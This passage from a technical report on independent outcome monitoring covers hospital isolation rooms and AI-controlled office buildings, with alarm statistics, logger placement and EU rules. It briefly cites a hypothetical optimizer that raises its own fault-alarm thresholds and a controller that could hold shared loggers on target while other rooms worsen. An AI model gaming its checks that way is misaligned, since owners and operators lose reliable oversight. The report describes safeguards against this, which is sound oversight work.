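Saravia, Raynor and Streifel (2007), in *A performance assessment of airborne infection isolation rooms*, give the recommended difference as at least 2.5 pascals (Pa). This is the pressure under a quarter of a millimetre of water, or about one part in 40,000 of atmospheric pressure. Roughly,

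pressure difference = 0.6 × [*Q* / (0.6 × *A*)]²

where *Q* is the extra air extracted, in cubic metres a second, and *A* is the total area of the gaps in square metres. The first 0.6 is half the density of air, and the second allows for the way air narrows as it passes through a gap. If the fans extract 50 litres a second more than they supply and the gaps total 0.04 square metres, the difference is 2.6 Pa. With twice the area of gaps it falls to 0.65 Pa, although the fans are running exactly as designed.

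The average pressure difference was 4.4 Pa in rooms with solid ceilings and 2.0 Pa in rooms with ceilings of loose tiles. The number of air changes an hour, which some hospitals knew only from the design documents, explained just 1.5% of the variation in pressure. A ventilation system that supplies the right amount of air can still leave a room without enough negative pressure.

### How the room monitor can be wrong

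A typical electronic monitor compares the pressure in the room with the pressure at a reference port, which should open into the corridor. Suppose the room's pressure is actually 0.5 Pa above the corridor's, so air is leaking out. Each of these faults could still make the monitor show an acceptable reading.

| Fault | Display | Reading with the two ports joined at the instrument | Smoke at the door |
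|---|---|---|---|
| Zero drift: the sensor reads 3 Pa too low | −2.5 Pa | −3 Pa, which reveals the fault | Flows out |
| Reference port opens into a ceiling space 3 Pa above the corridor | −2.5 Pa | 0 Pa | Flows out |
| Tube nearly blocked, so that pressure changes reach the sensor slowly | An earlier reading, perhaps −2.5 Pa | 0 Pa | Flows out |

If a technician joins the sensor's two ports, the pressure on both sides is equal and the sensor should read zero. This test finds zero drift, but it bypasses the tubes, so a monitor with a blocked tube or a badly placed port still passes. A smoke test at the door reveals the leak in all three cases because it doesn't depend on the sensor, the tubes or their calibration.

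If the same sensor controls the exhaust air, zero drift can cause the leak as well as hide it. The controller adjusts the exhaust until the display shows −2.5 Pa, but if the sensor reads 3 Pa too low, the room is actually 0.5 Pa above the corridor.

### Smoke tests in New York

The best-known comparison of monitors with smoke tests comes from the New York State Department of Health. *Identification of Factors That Disrupt Negative Air Pressurization of Respiratory Isolation Rooms* (Pavelchak, DePersis and colleagues, 2000) reports tests of 140 rooms in 38 facilities between 1992 and 1998. Hospitals accounted for 59% of the rooms, and prisons and other correctional facilities for 40%. Inspectors released visible smoke around each door and watched which way it moved at the bottom and through the gaps beside the frame.

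Air flowed outwards in 38% of the rooms, or about 53. In 54% of these rooms, the supply and exhaust air were out of balance. Other factors were anterooms shared between rooms (14%), turbulent airflow (11%) and inaccurate automatic controls (10%). The researchers warn that even a balanced ventilation system doesn't guarantee inward airflow.

Thirty-eight of the rooms had a continuous pressure monitor. In 19 of them, the smoke moved opposite to the direction the monitor indicated. The researchers attribute 14 of these errors to the limitations of the instruments and five to malfunctions. The errors weren't confined to one manufacturer or type of device, according to Hospital Employee Health's *Daily testing ordered for TB isolation rooms* (1999).

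With only 38 monitors, the result is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 35% to 65%. Even 35% would be very poor. If the monitored rooms leaked as often as the rest, someone who assumed that air flowed inwards in every room would have been right 62% of the time, while the monitors were right half the time.

One case shows why the second check has to be separate. A facility in the study used a computerised system, which Pavelchak and colleagues call state of the art, to both monitor and control its ventilation. The system malfunctioned in a room holding a patient with infectious, drug-resistant tuberculosis. Infection-control staff discovered the malfunction through their daily smoke test.

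The failure rates may not be typical, because the department tested these rooms during tuberculosis investigations, which could have led it to places with problems. But Saravia and colleagues cite two other studies with similar results. One found outward pressure in 45% of 115 rooms, and the other in 28% of 25. *Negative-Pressure Monitoring of Tuberculosis Isolation Rooms Within New York State Hospitals* (Pavelchak, Cummings and colleagues, 2001), a follow-up by the New York department, also supports daily smoke tests. It adds less than an outside study would, since several of the same people wrote it.

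### Monitors that don't lead to repairs

Saravia and colleagues later collected data on 678 isolation rooms, using a portable gauge with its probe under the closed door. Only 9% of the rooms were at positive pressure. Hospitals may have learned from the earlier failures, but the gauge or the choice of hospitals could also explain the difference.

The permanent monitors had not ensured good performance, however. About 76% of the rooms had one, but only 32% of the rooms reached the recommended 2.5 Pa, so at least about 44% of all rooms had a monitor and too little negative pressure. Saravia and colleagues didn't compare the displays with their gauge, so some monitors may have been wrong. Others may have shown the shortfall correctly, but a separate instrument is still of little use if its alarm limits are too loose or nobody acts on its readings.

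People are less likely to act on alarms that sound often. Pressure changes whenever somebody opens the door, so designers usually delay the alarm by 30 to 45 seconds, according to Health Facilities Management's *Planning and maintaining hospital air isolation rooms*. The delay is sensible, but it means short leaks don't trigger the alarm. The same article describes a second alarm display at the nurses' station or in the BAS. The nurses' station seems the better choice if the BAS also controls the room, because a BAS fault could otherwise stop both the ventilation and the warning.

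Pressure is also only one of the outcomes that matter. Some hospitals filter the air from isolation rooms and reuse it, and even a perfect pressure monitor would not detect a filter that lets too many particles through. High-efficiency (HEPA) filters should catch at least 99.97% of particles of a standard size. None of the nine banks of HEPA filters that Saravia and colleagues tested reached this figure, and only four caught even 99%. The particle counter included smaller particles than the standard tests use, but the researchers don't think this fully explains the results across all the filters they tested.

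### From monthly to daily checks

In 1994 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended a daily check of isolation rooms in use. For rooms with a pressure-sensing device, it recommended that hospitals verify the pressure by smoke or another measurement only once a month. In 1999 New York ordered hospitals to do a daily smoke test in every room with a potentially infectious tuberculosis patient, whether or not the room had a monitor.

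National advice later took the same approach. CDC's *Guideline for Isolation Precautions* (2007) recommends that hospitals check the air pressure of an occupied isolation room every day with smoke tubes, flutter strips or other visual indicators, "regardless of the presence of differential pressure sensing devices". The wording was still on CDC's website in July 2026. State rules or an accrediting body can make such a check compulsory.

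The change matters because a monitor fault that starts on a random day goes undiscovered, on average, for half the time between checks. That is about 15 days with monthly tests and half a day with daily tests.

Daily checks are still part of hospital routine. Winnipeg Regional Health Authority's *Airborne Precautions Highlights and Protocol* (2025) includes a form for daily pressure monitoring. Guam Memorial Hospital Authority's *JAM Session 12* requires a successful check before a patient enters a room, a work order if the room fails, and log entries twice a day. The main burden is labour. If each check takes two minutes, two a day take about 24 hours a year for a room in constant use.

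The smoke test shows the direction of the airflow but not the size of the pressure difference, so a room at −0.3 Pa can pass although it is far short of −2.5 Pa. It also covers only a few moments of the day. Saravia and colleagues cite measurements of four isolation rooms over two to three months in both summer and winter. The average difference was −0.3 Pa, but readings ranged from −1.3 to +0.7 Pa. A nurse could test such a room while air is flowing in and miss a leak an hour later. Continuous monitors cover the time between tests, so a hospital has good reason to use both.

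Nobody has shown how many infections the tests prevent. Margaret Oxtoby, who directed New York's tuberculosis bureau, told Hospital Employee Health that the state had found no health workers exposed to infectious tuberculosis because of faulty airflow. She thought the main risk came from patients not yet suspected of having the disease, who would not be in isolation rooms. She still wanted the tests, because an electronic display can be "falsely reassuring". The federal institute for workplace safety had received no reports of faulty monitors at the time, but this is weak evidence that they worked elsewhere, because a hospital that relies on a monitor can't report a fault it hasn't noticed.

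### How much of this an office needs

Daily checks on every instrument aren't justified in an office, where a biased thermometer wastes energy or makes people uncomfortable and finding it a month late does little harm. Occupants also help detect temperature faults, because they complain when a room is cold. They are much less likely to notice a shortage of outdoor air, as the California classrooms showed, so a separate check on ventilation is more useful in an office than a second thermometer in every room.

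The energy a fault wastes gives a rough idea of how often to test. The supply-air thermometer that read 2 degrees high wasted 2.4 kW of cooling and 2.4 kW of reheat. If the chiller delivers three units of cooling for each unit of electricity and the reheat coils are electric, the total is 3.2 kW of electricity. Over 2,500 working hours at 11 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $880 a year.

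Suppose one thermometer in 20 has such a fault, and the fault would last five years if nobody checked for it. The expected loss is 0.05 × 5 × $880, or $220 per air-handling unit. That could pay for a technician to test the thermometer when the unit is new and perhaps once more in the five years. It probably wouldn't pay for a permanent second sensor with its own recorder, calibration and data storage, unless the unit were much larger or the fault more common.

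Some rooms in an ordinary office building still need the stricter standard. A vaccine refrigerator in a third-floor clinic needs its own logger because the whole stock can spoil in one night.

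## Setting up an independent outcome monitor

An office can't check every room as often as a hospital checks an isolation room, so the owner has to decide which results matter most and where to measure them. In a column for Smart Buildings Magazine, engineer Matthew Marson writes that few owners ask for independent verification of an AI controller's behaviour, and fewer require a record of its decisions. He gives no figures, but the Las Vegas courthouse fits his description, since comfort was not one of the trial's main objectives.

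Suppose the owner of a 60-room office is about to let a supervisory controller choose the setpoints.

### Outcomes, limits and measures

The owner first works with the people affected, including the occupants, the operators and whoever pays the energy bill, to list the outcomes to monitor. Each outcome needs a limit and a duration, such as "no desk below 19 °C for more than two working hours". The owner should write these down before the software starts.

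The next step is to choose a measure for each outcome and note what it will miss.

| Outcome | Measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Comfortable temperature | Temperature logger at desk height | Draughts, and the chill from a cold window |
| Enough outdoor air | Carbon dioxide logger in occupied rooms, and a flow hood once a year | Smoke, formaldehyde and other pollutants |
| No damp | Humidity logger | Condensation inside walls |
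| Lower energy use | Utility meter, compared with a baseline model | Savings smaller than the normal variation |
| Satisfied occupants | Complaint log and short surveys | People who have stopped reporting |

*HVAC Controls (DDC/EMS/BAS) Evaluation Protocol* (Romberger, 2017) compares four methods for measuring energy savings. The most accurate is to meter the affected fans, pumps, heating and cooling before and after the change, in a wide range of weather and on every operating schedule. Evaluators rarely do this because the metering must start before the new controls are installed, which adds cost and can delay the installation. Using whole-building bills is much cheaper, but with less than two years of data after the change, the saving typically has to exceed 10% of baseline use to be detectable. The courthouse's 4.3% saving would be hard to detect from bills alone.

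Some control systems also log the power their equipment draws. Romberger accepts these logs if the evaluator checks them against a separate power measurement and corrects any difference. A single check will catch a wrong scale factor but not later drift, so it is worth repeating each year.

### Where to put the loggers

Temperature loggers belong where people sit or goods stand, out of direct sunlight and away from heaters, printers and supply grilles. Suppose six of the 60 rooms have a problem. If the owner picks rooms at random and puts one logger in each, 20 loggers have an 8% chance of missing all six, and ten have a 32% chance. If only one room has a problem, 20 loggers will miss it two times out of three. The owner can improve these odds by putting some loggers in rooms likely to have problems first, such as corner offices, meeting rooms and rooms at the far end of a duct. The rest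 should go in random rooms and be moved every few months, because nobody can predict every bad room.

### Keeping the monitor apart from the BAS

The monitor needs its own power, network, storage and calibration. Battery-powered loggers can send data over a mobile connection or to a phone carried round the building. The owner, or an outside firm with no stake in the savings, should hold the account that stores the data. The monitor may import readings from the BAS for comparison, but neither the BAS nor the supervisory controller should be able to write to the monitor.

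The same applies to the alarm settings. Marson describes a hypothetical optimizer that receives many fault alerts and raises its own thresholds to reduce them. Keeping the thresholds where the software can't change them would prevent this and takes no extra effort.

An incorrect clock or room label can spoil the comparison. If a room warms by 2 degrees in the first hour of the day, a logger whose clock is an hour out will appear to disagree with the thermostat by up to 2 degrees. Clock changes in spring and autumn are a common cause. A technician can check the room labels by holding a warm hand around each thermostat and watching which reading rises on the BAS screen.

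### Recording what is normal

The temperature at a desk is rarely exactly the same as at the thermostat in the same room, so the owner needs to know the normal offset between them before looking for changes.

The first measurement should be at the thermostat. A technician checks the logger against a reference thermometer, then leaves it beside the thermostat for a day. If the thermostat reads 0.2 °C higher than the logger, that is sensor error. The technician then moves the logger to the desk. If the difference grows to 0.6 °C, the other 0.4 °C is a real temperature difference between the thermostat and the desk.

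An owner who skips the first step may record a bias as normal, just as a virtual sensor does when it is trained on a biased thermometer's readings. For example, a thermostat that read 2 degrees high from the start would produce an offset of 2.4 °C, which the owner could mistake for the normal offset.

The offset also depends on the season, since a desk by a window is colder in January than in May. The owner should record it only during working hours, for several weeks of heating and several weeks of cooling, and keep a separate normal value for each season.

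### An alarm rule for slow drift

Suppose the desk normally averages 0.6 °C cooler than the thermostat over a working week, and this weekly offset has a standard deviation of 0.3 °C. The thermostat then starts to drift, reading a further 0.1 °C too high each week. The controller holds the reading at 21 °C, so the desk cools from 20.4 °C by 0.1 °C a week. If the only alarm were set to 19 °C at the desk, it would not go off until week 14.

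An alarm on the offset can work sooner. The simplest version has a fixed limit, for example a change of 0.9 °C, which is three standard deviations. It uses only the latest week and ignores the steady rise in the weeks before. A cumulative sum, a method from industrial quality control, uses those earlier weeks too:

*S*(this week) = the larger of 0 and *S*(last week) + *d* − 0.15

Here *d* is the change in the offset from its normal 0.6 °C, and the alarm sounds when *S* exceeds 1.5. The 0.15, called the allowance, is half a standard deviation and stops small random changes from building up. Because *S* can't fall below zero, months of normal readings don't delay a later alarm. These are the results without random variation.

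| Week | Change in offset *d*, °C | *d* − 0.15 | Cumulative sum *S* | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.05 | 0 | |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.20 | |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.45 | |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.80 | |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 1.25 | |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 1.80 | Cumulative sum |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 2.45 | |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 3.20 | Fixed limit |

The cumulative sum has a larger advantage when the drift is slower. With a drift of 0.01 °C a week, the cumulative sum would alarm in week 32 and the fixed limit in week 90. Random variation narrows the gap, because one unusually high week can set off the fixed limit early. With a drift of 0.1 °C a week, the fixed limit would alarm after 7.5 weeks on average and the cumulative sum after about 6.5.

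Any such rule will sometimes give false alarms. To catch drift in both directions, the owner runs two sums for each logger, one for a growing offset and one for a shrinking one. If the weekly values are independent and normally distributed, the pair gives a false alarm about once every 465 weeks per logger, compared with about once every 370 weeks for the fixed limit of 0.9 °C. The fixed limit would have to fall to 0.7 °C to alarm in week 7, as the cumulative sum does, and it would then give a false alarm about once a year per logger. With 20 loggers, that is one false alarm every two or three weeks, compared with one every 23 weeks for the cumulative sums.

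If the owner lowers the limit on *S* from 1.5 to 1.2, the alarm comes a little sooner, in week 6, but false alarms become nearly three times as frequent.

In practice, a cold spell can shift the offsets for several weeks in a row, which makes false alarms more frequent. The standard deviation is also an estimate, uncertain by about a fifth after 12 weeks of data. If the true value is 0.4 °C instead of 0.3 °C, the cumulative sums give a false alarm about every 63 weeks per logger. An owner who gets more alarms than expected in the first year should therefore check the sensors against a reference thermometer and, if none has drifted, recalculate the normal range.

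The strongest practical objection to adding more sensors is that people may ignore the alarms. Suppose one of the 20 thermostats starts to drift each year. The cumulative sums would also produce about two false alarms a year, so roughly a third of alarms would be real. That rate is tolerable if the first response is a ten-minute visit with a thermometer, but not if every alarm shuts down the AI.

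### Who responds, and what replaces the AI

An alarm on the offset means that the thermostat, the logger or the room has changed, and a reference thermometer can usually show which.

| What the technician finds | Likely cause | What to do until the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat disagrees with the reference | Biased control sensor | Change the setpoint by the measured error |
| Logger disagrees with the reference | Faulty monitor | Replace the logger and leave the controller running |
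| Both are right, but the desk is too cold | Poor setpoint, blocked airflow or a change in the room | Restore the original setpoint and look for the physical cause |

The fallback has to suit the fault, because switching off the AI is not always a safe response. If the thermostat is biased, the original controls will use the same wrong reading and leave the room just as cold. For a carbon dioxide sensor that reads low, the fallback may be a fixed damper position that supplies enough air, as measured with a flow hood.

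The owner should name a person on each shift who may override the AI without permission from the vendor or a manager, and give that person a tested way to do it. If returning control to the original system depends on the vendor's server, operators can't do it when the server is down. Running the building on its original schedules for one ordinary day every few months tests the handover and keeps the operators in practice.

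### A half-hour check by a technician

A technician can also compare a building's sensors with separate ones during a visit, without installing permanent loggers. In *FADED*, Smagulova and Cerpa describe a method for doing this in a room after a complaint. The technician puts a small wireless thermometer on the wall or a desk and attaches a second instrument to the air vent to measure the temperature and speed of the supply air. Both instruments send their readings to a phone.

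The technician then changes the supply temperature or airflow through the BAS. The changing readings help separate faults that look alike in a steady room. For example, a thermometer that always reads 2 degrees high and one that reads 10% high show the same temperature at 20 °C but not at 25 °C. For 30 minutes, the phone collects a reading from each instrument and its matching BAS sensor every five minutes. A model sorts each set of 14 readings into one of six classes: normal, constant bias, drift, wrong scale, loss of precision or complete failure. If a sensor is faulty, a second model estimates the size of the error.

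In tests, the method correctly classified 99.57% of room-temperature cases and raised false alarms on 0.06% of healthy ones. Accuracy was 98.67% for supply temperature and 99.01% for airflow. It could also estimate a constant bias in a room thermometer closely enough to correct the reading to within about 0.1 °C on average.

These figures are weak evidence of how the model would perform on real faults. Smagulova and Cerpa took six months of readings from a university building, kept those that the facility manager considered normal, and altered them mathematically to simulate faults. For room temperature, they expanded 690 sets of readings into 4,000 examples and used a quarter of them for testing. They don't report keeping examples made from the same readings together when they split the data, so the test set may have included close copies of the training data.

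The simulated drift is also far faster than that of an ageing sensor. The slowest simulated drift for a room thermometer was 0.05 °C every five minutes, or 0.6 °C an hour. A thermometer that drifts by 1 °C a year moves by less than a ten-thousandth of a degree during the visit, so the technician would see it as a constant bias. The method missed about 5% of biases of 1 °C and none of 2 °C or more, which suggests it would catch such a sensor once the error had grown large enough.

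The field trial covered only four rooms. In two rooms without complaints, the method classed all the sensors as normal. In a third room, which had poor ventilation, it classed the airflow sensor as stuck at a reading of about 71 litres a second. The fourth room was too hot, and the method reported several sensor faults. But the room barely responded to commands, and the researchers suspected a faulty actuator. They report no separate tests that confirmed these diagnoses.

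The wireless room thermometer is accurate to ±0.3 °C and the building's own thermometers to ±0.36 °C, so technicians can't tell which is wrong when the readings differ only slightly. Smagulova and Cerpa acknowledge that the method fails if the portable instruments are faulty. Technicians can reduce that risk by checking the instruments against a more accurate thermometer before each round.

The method would take about 77 hours to cover all 154 zones in the university building, at half an hour each, so it is better suited to rooms with complaints and to a yearly sample than to continuous monitoring. It complements the active damper tests that Fernandez and colleagues developed, which look for faults in the air-handling unit rather than in the rooms.

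### Loggers that drift too

Added sensors also drift. In *Physics-Informed Detection of Faulty Sensors in Smart Buildings*, Lutz, Nothstine and Thomas examined 395 days of data from 19 devices at the University of Virginia. The devices produced 76 sets of readings, covering temperature, humidity, carbon dioxide and volatile organic compounds. They compared each sensor with the group median and fitted a straight line to the difference. They found a significant trend in 25 sensors. In 13 of these, the trend was large enough to call critical, for example more than 1 °C a year for temperature or 10 percentage points a year for humidity.

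The researchers then inspected the 13 critical sensors and found that all of them were near doors, vents, stairs or other sources of heat, moisture or moving air. None of the ten stable sensors they checked was in such a place. They concluded that poor locations had worn the sensors out faster.

The sensors could equally have been working and recording real differences between locations. A humidity sensor in an office with a coffee machine and a dehumidifier should differ from the median of other rooms, and the difference may change with the seasons or with people's habits. The steepest trend, 56 percentage points a year, came from only 235 days of data. The paper also gives conflicting figures for how well some of the trend lines fit. For one humidity sensor, the line explains 2.9% of the variation according to the text and 41.2% according to the table. A reference instrument beside each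 sensor could have shown whether it was working, but the researchers do not report using one.

The study therefore provides little evidence about how fast cheap sensors age, but it is good evidence that a trend in the data isn't enough to tell whether a sensor is ageing or conditions in the room are changing. An imperfect logger is still useful if its errors are unlikely to match the thermostat's and somebody checks it regularly.

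Those checks are probably the largest running cost. Lutz and colleagues assume $150 for a planned calibration, so calibrating 20 loggers every year would cost $3,000, more than a third of the roughly $8,300 that the courthouse's energy saving might have been worth. The building's own staff could instead compare each logger with one good thermometer, which takes about ten minutes per logger. At the paper's assumed labour rate of $75 an hour, checking all 20 once a year would cost $250. For an ordinary office, the sensible choice is to have staff check the loggers and pay for professional calibration only of the reference thermometer.

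### What complaints and surveys can detect

People can report discomfort that no logger measures, such as a draught or glare, and their reports involve no installation cost. At the Las Vegas courthouse, complaints about muggy air coincided with a shortage of airflow.

Mosteiro Romero and Itard studied complaints alongside sensor data in a seven-floor office in Delft, Netherlands. They used a diagnostic Bayesian network, a program that calculates how likely each possible fault is, given the symptoms. Data from 2022 and 2023 showed that some of the building's carbon dioxide sensors were reading below 400 ppm, which is less than outdoor air contains, so those sensors had to be wrong. The building used the same sensors to control its ventilation.

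In the summer of 2024, the building's managers noticed more complaints. That autumn, the researchers put extra sensors in the offices of 15 volunteers and asked them to report their comfort and any use of windows or radiators through a phone app. The results changed as the researchers gave the program more information:

- With only the building's own data, the program could tell whether a whole zone was within the expected range, and it pointed to the carbon dioxide sensors and the air-handling units.
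- The extra room sensors confirmed that the building's carbon dioxide readings were wrong.
- With the volunteers' reports added, open windows became the most likely explanation for discomfort with the temperature.

A complaint log is a poor early warning. In the study, some sensors had been giving impossible readings at least a year before complaints rose, and a simple check for values below the outdoor level would have found them. The study doesn't establish that the bad sensors caused the complaints, though.

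Complaints are least useful for detecting slow or invisible changes, such as air going stale, and nobody complains about an empty room or a high energy bill. An owner should record the room, time and type of problem for each complaint, and track the number of complaints per 100 people present. The owner should be somewhat suspicious if complaints fall to zero, because people also stop complaining when they think it won't help.

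A survey reaches people who wouldn't call to complain. It is most useful as one short question, such as whether the person feels too warm or too cold now, because you can match the answer with a logger's reading at that moment. But small surveys are imprecise. If three of 15 respondents feel cold, the true share in the building could be anywhere from about 4% to 48%.

People also tire of answering surveys. Mosteiro Romero and Itard expect participation to fall over time, and they are developing models that predict each person's preferences from past answers. Such models may help a controller, but they can't replace surveys as an independent check. If conditions change in a way not covered by the model's data, it may predict that occupants are comfortable when they aren't. Surveying a different random group each month spreads the burden while still collecting answers from real occupants.

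### When the optimizer wants the monitor's data

If the monitor's 20 loggers are more accurate than the thermostats, the vendor will reasonably ask to use them, since a controller should work better with temperatures measured at the desks than in the corridor. But the shared loggers would no longer be independent, and the controller could hold their readings on target while conditions in other rooms got worse.

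The owner can share most of the loggers' readings with the supervisory controller and hold some back. Machine learning developers similarly test a model on data they kept out of its training. In the office, the controller might receive readings from 15 loggers while five remain hidden. If the rooms with shared loggers stay comfortable and those with hidden ones get colder, the controller is probably maintaining comfort better where it receives readings than in the rest of the building.

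The comparison works best if the owner looks at changes from each room's own normal temperature, because rooms differ for many harmless reasons. If these changes have a standard deviation of 0.3 °C, the difference between the two groups has a standard error of

0.3 × √(1/15 + 1/5) = 0.15 °C

A gap of about 0.3 °C would then stand out. With two hidden loggers and 18 shared ones, the gap would have to be about 0.45 °C to stand out. The owner should choose the hidden rooms at random, because if the loggers shared with the vendor covered all the easy rooms, the hidden rooms would look worse under any controller.

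Hidden loggers can also lose their independence if an operator adjusts the software each time one shows a problem, because the software gradually comes to fit those five rooms as well. Moving the loggers to new rooms every few months limits this. The vendor should see only a summary of the results, because a vendor who knew the exact locations could easily give those rooms special attention, even unintentionally.

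Sensors whose readings are withheld from the controller show whether conditions are good in rooms it doesn't monitor. To find out whether the AI caused those conditions, the owner still needs an alternating test like the one in the chiller plants.

### What the law and official guidance ask for

The EU's 2024 directive on the energy performance of buildings comes closest to requiring this kind of monitoring. It requires member states to mandate building automation, where technically and economically feasible, in non-residential buildings with heating or air-conditioning systems above 290 kW, and by the end of 2029 in those with systems above 70 kW. Since 29 May 2026, these automation systems are also supposed to be able to monitor indoor environmental quality. New non-residential zero-emission buildings need devices to monitor and regulate indoor air quality, as do existing non-residential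 buildings undergoing major renovation, where feasible.

The directive doesn't require the monitor to be separate from the controls. Guidance from the industry association Eurovent (2024) accepts devices that do both jobs. A single carbon dioxide sensor could therefore control a damper and provide the evidence that the air is good. If that sensor reads too low, the building could still meet the monitoring requirement.

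Inspections may not catch inaccurate sensor readings. iTeh Standards' *Checklist of compliance of building automation with EPBD requirements* describes a declaration by the owner, supporting records, and worksheets and spot checks for inspectors. These cover the automation system's capabilities, such as logging energy use and monitoring indoor conditions. An inspector would need a reference instrument to check whether the readings are right.

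The European Commission's *Technical building systems, indoor environmental quality and inspections* (2025), a guide to the directive, notes that a full test of whether hot and chilled water reach every part of a building correctly may cost too much for a routine inspection. It suggests instead checking the records of recent work and taking spot measurements of temperature, pressure and flow. The same approach would suit indoor air, using a calibrated portable instrument in a few occupied rooms.

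The directive should make an independent monitor easier to run, because it requires that owners, tenants and managers have direct access to their building systems' data at no extra cost, and that third parties can have access with their consent. An owner could then compare logger readings with the BAS's own without negotiating with the controls vendor.

These duties reach owners through national laws, which member states had to adopt and report by 29 May 2026. According to the EU Construction Platform's *Commission urges EU countries to implement reinforced building energy rules* (2026), the Commission announced on 15 July that it had sent formal notices to all 27 states because none had fully done so, and that they had two months to reply. Eunews' *Italy still facing EU infringement over energy efficiency and building renovations* (2026) reports that on 1 October the Commission moved to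 the next stage against nine states for failing to submit draft renovation plans, a separate duty under the same directive. Owners therefore have to check what their national law already requires.

The EU's AI Act probably won't fill the gap. Its duties for high-risk systems, due from December 2027, include accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight, which would all be useful here. But the high-risk list covers AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as the supply of heating, water, gas or electricity. Software that chooses an office's setpoints to save energy doesn't normally qualify. AI that protects a district heating network from dangerous pressure might qualify, and so might AI used as a safety component in a regulated product such as a lift or a gas boiler.

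Guidance from security agencies is voluntary but applies more directly. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment, including a BAS. The agencies wrote mainly for operators of critical infrastructure. They advise operators to understand AI's risks before adopting it, test it, keep people responsible for important decisions, and have a fail-safe for when it goes wrong. For an office, that would mean naming the person who can override the AI and testing the original controls before anyone needs them.
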